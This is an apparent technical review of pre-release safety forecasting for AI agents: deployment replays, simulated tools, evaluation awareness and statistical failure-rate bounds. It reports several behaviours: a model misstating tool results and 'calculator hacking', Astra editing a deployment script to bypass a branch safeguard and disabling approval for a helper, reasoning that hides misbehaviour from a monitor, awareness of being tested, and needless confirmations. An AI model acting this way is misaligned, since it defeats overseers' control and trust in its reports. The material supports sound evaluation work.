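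In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new language model failed any prompt, so the test could not show which was worse.

In the other 14 cases, where the real change was smaller, the replay was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9. Before release, a developer can see the size of the forecast change but not the size of the real one. In the published figures, the replay forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases, and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. A large forecast change is therefore a useful warning, even though some of the real changes were small.

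### The test that failed

Williams and colleagues also tested the forecast rates themselves. Their main preregistered hypothesis was that the replay would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2, but the results did not support this.

They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real outcome. If a forecast assigns misbehaviour probability q, and K of N real replies show misbehaviour, the loss is −[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N. The loss is lowest when q equals the real rate, K/N. The replay forecasts had a lower loss than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but their average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

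A few categories account for most of the result, because an error in a common behaviour adds more to the loss. These are the rates per 100,000 replies for some of the best and worst forecasts:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
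| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive, since the rate more than tripled. In the last row, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, and it rose when the forecast was for a fall. Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "calculator hacking". It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in this period, so this one success is weak evidence of how many others the search would find. A control model would not help here, because using the browser is a permitted action.

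The replay forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look worse. Against Challenging Prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the new ones and 0.047 after the corrections, so they do not present this result as confirmatory. The original forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either competitor.

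OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

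### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second replay and R the real rate. Then:

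F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

F and S use the same language model and environment, so F/S measures the effect of the older conversations. S and R use the same language model and the same kind of openings, so S/R measures the effect of the environment. These two effects can offset each other, for example if one doubles the estimate and the other halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

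Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, a difference they have since corrected. Tools that depend on outside information, such as web search, are harder to reproduce. The researchers did not identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking. This is a reason to run an agent's replays through the product's own control code, since a different prompt or tool setup could change what the language model does.

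A developer can measure S/R before a new release by replaying the current language model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that release, describes this check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. To forecast how behaviour would change, OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, which cancels any bias that affects both equally. But OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, so these improvements have not had a comparable test against results after release.

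Using more recent conversations may reduce the other error. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single language model was in use than from one release to the next, though OpenAI also changed its system prompt during these periods.

### Replaying coding agents

A chat reply may need no tools, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. Letting an unreleased language model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each, which can contain many tool calls.

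The simulator had four aids:

| Aid | How it helps | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeated calls get their recorded results, including temporary failures | Calls on a path that the old language model did not take |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The simulator can run commands and return real output | Commands that need a network or other outside state |
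| A database of past calls and replies | Shows what a tool's replies usually look like | Whether a typical reply is right for this call |
| Read-only access to network services | Supplies real information for lookups | The effects of writes that the simulator cannot carry out |

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also GPT-5.4, the shared opening and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

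As a second check, GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex runs. Its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of those in the real runs. This check is more useful for forecasting than the judge's verdict because it measures the behaviour being forecast.

Later use also provides some evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast an increase in actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' use then showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol already in use inside the company, so the forecast was not based only on the old language model's traffic.

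### What a fooled judge shows about control faults

A result near 50% shows that this judge could rarely tell the two endings apart, but the simulated tools may still have behaved differently from the real ones. A wrong error code, such as 400 in place of 401, can look normal to a judge and still make the refund agent's code take the wrong branch.

The average can also hide rare mistakes. If a judge recognised the simulation in 1% of pairs and guessed in the rest, it would still pick the simulated ending as the real one 49.5% of the time. That 1% could include every lost reply and expired approval in the sample, which are the events that most need testing.

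The judge was also the same language model as the simulator, so it may have shared some of the simulator's misconceptions. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated ending over the real one about 42% of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell them apart, it recognised roughly one simulation in six.

Some faults also do not appear in a transcript, such as a second payment that only the payment service records. A simulator that keeps no such record cannot reveal them, however realistic its replies are.

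Replay can still reveal weaknesses in control logic by showing what a language model tries to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 internal Codex tasks through the product's own control code, with simulated tool replies. In one replay, a user asked Astra to deploy code from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried again. In another, it set up an hourly helper and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions.

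A control model that treated either safeguard as fixed would omit these actions, so a search that found no failures in it would not rule them out in the real agent. The developer can add the actions to the control model and repeat the search, or move the safeguard somewhere the language model cannot edit it. As with simulated customers, this use does not require accurate rates, only confirmation that the real tools would allow the same action.

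The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times in these replays, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied on each language model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the difference could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

### Whether the language model can tell it is being tested

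A language model may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replays and ordinary tests, all with GPT-5.2. For the first row below, they gave the finished transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from a test. For the other two rows, a monitor read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the run.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary tests |
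|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ordinary tests included public coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for deception and cheating. They were often recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The first row shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise these tests when asked, but not that it always noticed them or changed its behaviour during them. The much lower figures in the second row may be underestimates, because the language model may have recognised some tests without writing that down.

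In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new language model has to continue another model's conversation, often with simulated tools, which might look less natural to it. In the later Codex replays, the reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of runs in the original traffic. The original runs came from several language models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of simulation. Even so, the close match with GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer language models.

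Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an outside group, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Given this rate and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Tool failures may make a language model suspect that it is being tested. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that tool errors and unexpected file changes prompt models to mention testing in both real and simulated runs. The commenter suggests that this is why such mentions were rarer in replays without simulated tools. If so, the lower rate is partly due to the absence of these failures rather than to greater realism. Fault-injection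 tests could increase models' suspicion further.

Signs of a test do not affect fixed control code. The refund agent's software compares the approved order with the requested one in the same way whether the customer is real or called "Test User 1". A retry limit of two works the same way even if the payment service is unconvincing, as long as its replies take the code down the right branches. Developers can therefore test control code with obviously artificial data. The language model's next action, however, may depend on anything in its input, including signs of a test.

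Evaluation awareness can still leave control code untested. If a language model never requests a forbidden refund because its input looks like a test, the code that should block the refund never runs during testing. Testers can avoid this by scripting a reply that contains the request. A control model that leaves the language model's choice of request open covers this case automatically.

### What replayed traffic cannot reach

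Old conversations cannot show how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time. A developer could add a new refund tool to a replay, but the customers in the sample did not know they could ask for a refund. People may also give a more capable agent longer or riskier tasks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how the method would handle a sudden change in what a language model can do.

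Replayed traffic also misses rare events. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Adversarial tests and fault injection can create such situations directly, but they do not measure how often these occur in real use.

Replaying a single turn also misses failures that develop over several turns. For example, a new language model might record the wrong order number in one turn and refund that order three turns later. If the replay begins just before the refund, the old language model has already recorded the right number, so the fault never appears. A longer replay would let the new language model make the mistake, but the simulator would have to keep the changed record consistent through every later call, and the user's old replies might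 no longer fit the conversation.

The method also needs traffic from a similar product, which a company launching its first agent does not have. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two language models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

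OpenAI notes in a companion post that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that usage has changed since. The WildChat results also cover only chat. A refund agent can't make its characteristic mistakes in public conversations that have no refund tool, order database or approval step. Its developer would have to start with written cases and simulated customers, and could add replays once the agent had real users who let the developer use their conversations.

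## Failure rates, sample sizes and coverage

A search with open choices can prove that no order is refunded twice, whatever the language model does, but it cannot rule out failures that depend on the language model's judgement, such as a refund for the wrong amount. The developer needs to know how often these failures happen. They can run the agent many times and count the failures, or replace the open choices with probabilities measured from recorded runs and calculate the chance of reaching a bad state.

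### From open choices to probabilities

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Markov decision process, the standard way to combine choices with chance. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action leads to one or more next states with given probabilities. For example, the language model may choose to send a refund, and the payment service's reply is then lost 1% of the time. If a policy picks actions based only on the current state, the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has one fixed set of probabilities for the next state.

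The model checker Storm can also compute the highest probability of failure under any policy. This gives a worst case that holds for every language model, but the developer still has to measure the service's own failure rates. If the developer knows only that a rate lies between 1% and 3%, Storm can use that range.

The developer builds a chain for the language model in use by recording runs and grouping similar situations into states, such as "refund approved, nothing sent yet". If the runs left state s n(s) times, and n(s,t) of those steps went to state t, the estimated probability of going from s to t is n(s,t) / n(s).

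The rest is matrix algebra. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between states in which the run is still going. Let r contain, for each of those states, the probability of moving directly to one particular ending, such as "wrong amount refunded". Then:

- N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends.
- N r gives the probability of ever reaching that ending, from each starting state.
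- (I − Qᵈ) N r gives the probability of reaching it within d steps.

### What one retry changes

Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.90, fails visibly with probability 0.08 and fails silently with probability 0.02. The software retries after a visible failure, but it stops after a silent one, which looks like success.

With one retry, the probability of success is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. The probability of silent failure rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0216, because the retry can also fail silently. In 10,000 tasks, the retry cuts visible failures from 800 to 64 and raises silent ones from 200 to 216.

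The matrix formulas give the same answer. The only unfinished state is "attempting", so Q is 0.08 and N is 1 / 0.92. The probability of success within two attempts is (1 − 0.08²) × 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.972. Unlimited retries would raise it only to 0.978, and the remaining 0.022 is the probability of a silent failure.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − δ)ʳ, for r attempts that each succeed with probability δ. With two attempts at 0.90, this gives 0.99, on the assumption that every failure triggers a retry. Checking the result can bring an agent closer to that figure. If a check exposed three-quarters of the silent failures, one retry would give a success rate of 0.9855 and a silent failure rate of 0.0055. The check can still be wrong because it may read outdated or incomplete data, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* points out.

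All these figures assume that the second attempt has the same chances as the first, whatever caused the first to fail. Suppose instead that 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. An attempt at an easy task succeeds with probability 0.98 and fails in each way with probability 0.01. An attempt at a hard task succeeds with probability 0.18, fails visibly with probability 0.71 and fails silently with probability 0.11. Averaged over all tasks, a single attempt has the same probabilities as before, but a retry helps much less:

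| Outcome | One attempt | One retry, independent attempts | One retry, easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.922 |
| Visible failure | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| Silent failure | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

Most visible failures now come from hard tasks, so most retries are attempts at hard tasks. A test with only one attempt per task cannot distinguish the two cases.

Real coding agents are far from independent. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compares the published results of three agents with what independent attempts would give. A task counts as solved if any attempt solves it:

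| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent, retrying in the same conversation | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| USEagent, starting afresh | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands, starting afresh | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |

Yang attributes the first gap to the failed attempt, which stays in the conversation and misleads the language model. He attributes the other two to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could also explain the first. Yang's model fits the Verdent result almost exactly, but it has one adjustable parameter and was fitted to only that result. Clearing the conversation before a retry may still help, though the two agents that started afresh fell even further short of the independent prediction.

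Dependence between the steps of a workflow can raise its success rate. If 20 steps each succeed independently with probability 0.972, the whole workflow succeeds 57% of the time. If failures cluster in a few runs instead, more than 57% of runs can finish without one.

### How many runs a test needs

The retry example assumes the probabilities are known, but a developer has to estimate them. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At the same confidence, it takes about 300 such runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

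Many published tests are too small to reliably detect low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a language model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. The model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts.

Each failure raises the number of runs needed. For a failure-rate limit of 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The developer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because extending a 45-run test to 77 after seeing a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass and brings the true confidence below 90%.

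Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than setting a limit on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate in n independent runs differs from the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Therefore ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450, runs are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is. If the rate is known to be near 2%, the normal approximation gives only about 750 runs, but a margin of one percentage point is then half the rate.

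Proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that has been proved correct on all inputs outside a certain region. If real inputs fall into that region with probability w, only the region needs sampling, which cuts the number of runs by a factor of 1/w. For example, suppose the control code guarantees that money can move only through the refund tool, and 5% of customer requests reach that tool. To show that fewer than one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment, the developer needs to show that fewer than 2% of the requests that reach the tool lead to one. That takes about 150 runs with no wrong payment instead of 3,000, provided that the 5% is accurate and the runs are typical of requests that reach the tool.

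These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that the test detects every failure. Running one prompt 3,000 times therefore supports a failure rate limit of 0.1% for that prompt only. If the grader misses silent failures, the limit applies only to visible ones.

### Learning a chain with an error guarantee

A Markov chain contains many estimated probabilities, and their errors combine. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for collecting runs until the combined error is small enough. ProbGuard monitors agents already in operation, but a developer could use the same procedure before release.

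One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert excludes impossible combinations and transitions. The procedure then repeats four steps:

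1. Record a run and convert each moment into a state.
2. Add the run's transitions to the counts.
3. Estimate each possible transition as (n(s,t) + 1) / (n(s) + k), where k is the number of possible transitions out of state s.
4. Stop if every state has had enough visits; otherwise record another run.

Adding one to each count, known as Laplace smoothing, gives unseen transitions in the chain a nonzero probability. If the runs left a state ten times and one of its three possible successors never occurred, that successor gets a probability of 1/13.

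Given enough visits, the chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the visits bring every estimated transition probability within ε/B of its true value, where B measures how much the chain can amplify small errors. By an earlier theorem, the error in the final probability is at most B times the largest transition error, and so at most ε.

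The number of visits needed grows with B². For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks needed between 530 and 100,000 runs. In a second set of experiments, on simulated self-driving cars, B was between 10 million and 100 million. The cars stayed in the same state on more than 99.9% of steps, so a tiny error in the estimated chance of leaving it could greatly change the result. The researchers therefore switched to unsmoothed counts, which have a weaker guarantee and needed 185 to 1,016 runs.

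They actually used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the chains they tested. The monitor was still useful. It stepped in when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below a threshold, either by halting the robot or by warning its language model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
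| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

These results show that the chain could identify risky situations, which is easier than estimating a failure rate accurately. On the driving task, a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms in safe runs, but a threshold of 0.5 raised false alarms in 75% of safe runs, and 0.7 did so in every safe run.

### When the current state is not enough

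ProbGuard's guarantee also assumes the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the current state. The bound does not cover errors caused by states that leave out something important, however many runs the developer records.

A language model's next action can depend on everything in its context. Two runs of the refund agent may both be in the state "choosing, nothing approved", but in one the customer has already complained twice about a rejected request. The control code treats both runs the same, but the language model may act differently in each. The easy and hard tasks above cause the same problem. A chain with one "attempting" state predicts the same chance of success for every attempt, but a retry in that example succeeds only 27% of the time. Adding a separate "retrying" state would fix this for the second attempt, but a third attempt would succeed only 18%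 of the time and need its own state.

Memory that lasts between sessions also makes whole runs depend on each other. If an agent saves a wrong rule about refunds on Monday, every later run may repeat the mistake. Tests that start each run with an empty memory would miss this.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a chain fits before using it. Its software, TraceToChain, automatically groups similar steps into states and applies two checks. The first compares the predicted time to success with the observed times, and the second tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. Both checks are needed. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the previous state mattered, the timing check rejected none of the chains and the second check rejected all of them.

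The main experiment simulated seven kinds of agent, with 200 runs to fit each chain and another 200 to test it. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never more than 0.053 from the observed share of successful runs. A Markov chain generated all the runs, so the experiment shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. The paper leaves testing on real runs from tau-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, for future work.

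*Automata from Agent Traces* learned state machines from real runs in twelve public datasets and used them to predict failures, in some cases before a run had finished. The states therefore contain some of the information needed to predict what happens next, but not necessarily all of it.

Developers can add more history to the states, but the number of visits needed grows quickly. Estimating one transition probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 visits to its state by Hoeffding's bound, or about 62,000 visits for the refund agent's 84 states. Adding five yes-or-no facts, such as whether an earlier attempt failed, could multiply the states by 32 and raise the visits to almost two million. Rare states would need even more runs, because most runs never reach them. If the state included the whole conversation, almost every state would occur only once, and the counts would be useless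 for predicting new conversations.

Another option is to remove the history from the prompt. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a checker for language models that receive only the current state. The checker prompts the language model for an action in the starting state and adds the states that the action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state, then uses Storm to compute the exact probability of failure. Fixed random seeds make the language model give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

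One study tested five small open models on three toy tasks. In one task, the player has to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid, often slipping sideways, without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional program trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but it also could not reach the goal, because its choices could lead to only four states and crossing the grid takes at least seven.

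The results are weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable, but they do show how much time the method can take. The run with DeepSeek-R1 1.5B took more than four hours on the frozen lake, which has 17 states, and the run on a simplified stock market timed out after five hours. The largest chain that the checker completed had 691 states. Removing the conversation from a real agent's prompt would also remove information the agent needs.

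### What an update does to old results

A failure rate describes one combination of language model, prompt, tools and users. If any of them changes, the old runs are no longer a sample of what the agent will do. Some results survive a change better than others:

| Change | Search of the control model | Measured failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Still valid, unless the prompt alone enforces a rule the search assumed | Measure again |
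| New language-model version | Still valid | Measure again |
| New tool | Repeat with the new action | Measure again |
| New retry limit | Repeat | Recalculate from the chain, then confirm with new runs |
| New mix of customers | Still valid | Reweight the old runs if the new mix is known; otherwise measure again |

A small edit can greatly change a failure rate, so the developer can't use the size of the edit to bound the change. It is also risky to assume that rates stay the same when the language model changes, since one kind of misbehaviour more than tripled between two releases in OpenAI's replays. A company that had 3,000 clean runs with the old language model therefore can't count them as runs with the new one. Some providers update a language model without changing its name, so the developer may not know that the old results no longer apply.

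*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the test is allowed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time and miss a real drop 10% of the time. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reduces this with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear and used 78% fewer runs in the paper's experiments. The test can also return "inconclusive", which is more accurate than passing an agent after too few runs.

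### Coverage of states, paths and inputs

Coverage can refer to states and transitions, paths, or inputs. State coverage is the share of the control model's states that the tests reached, and transition coverage is the share of steps between states that they took. Path coverage counts whole sequences of steps. If the agent can loop without a limit, there are infinitely many paths, so the developer has to set a maximum length. Input coverage concerns what the language model reads, including customers' messages, tool results and earlier conversation.

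The first version of the refund agent had seven possible runs. A developer can produce all seven with the single message "please refund order A" by changing only whether the payment service replies. Together, these runs cover every state, transition and path in the control model. But if customers' messages varied in ten ways, such as language, tone and the number of orders mentioned, with three options for each, there would be 59,049 combinations, and the tests would have covered one. If the language model's replies were scripted, the tests would not have tested the model on even that combination.

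Wording alone can change the outcome. *ReliabilityBench* gave agents the same 20 tasks in different words, with details reordered, irrelevant information added or corrections made partway through. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, although the control code and the tasks were the same. Each figure comes from only 160 runs, and newer language models may be less affected.

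Developers cannot list every input, but they can set an upper limit on the chance that the next run fails in a way the tests have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that works like a series of bets that the chance is below some value u. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(u − X), where X is 1 if the run produced a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or higher, the bets do not make money on average, so there is at most a 5% chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount. If it does, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. Unlike a test with a fixed number of runs, this method remains valid however often the developer checks the result.

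A test of this method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and its descriptions formed 538 groups. Bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. Getting below 10% is a modest achievement, because at most 21% of the sessions contained any failure. The limit also gives every new failure the same weight, whether the agent misnames a file or deletes a database.

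### Whether coverage predicts faults

High coverage is useful only if test suites with higher coverage find more faults, and the evidence for this in ordinary software is mixed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which code coverage was not strongly correlated with fault detection among test suites of the same size. Larger suites have higher coverage and find more faults, which can make coverage look more informative than it is. The share of deliberately inserted faults that a suite catches predicts its ability to find faults better than coverage does.

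For code that a language model has written from a prompt, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) had more success with a measure of how much of the prompt the tests cover. Test suites with higher prompt coverage tended to find more faults, even among suites of equal size. On two benchmarks, new tests guided by prompt coverage found 31 and 28 faults that tests guided by code coverage missed, while those guided by code coverage found 4 and 5 that the prompt coverage tests missed.

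A test can also reach a fault without detecting it. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests written by language models often triggered faults in generated code but rarely detected them, mostly because the tests expected the wrong result. An agent test could likewise cover a silent failure and still pass if it checks only that the payment service replied.

No published evidence appears to show that any coverage measure predicts how many faults a test suite finds in an agent. Bhardwaj defines five measures, covering tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and language models, and proves that adding tests never lowers them. Any coverage measure should have this property, but a useless one could have it too. A direct study would insert known faults into an agent, build many test suites of equal size, and compare how many faults the suites with high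 and low coverage find. Some of these faults could come from Bhardwaj's software, which can alter an agent's prompts, tools, language model and context. Until someone runs such a study, developers can use coverage to find untested parts of the control logic, but they cannot treat high coverage as evidence of a low failure rate.
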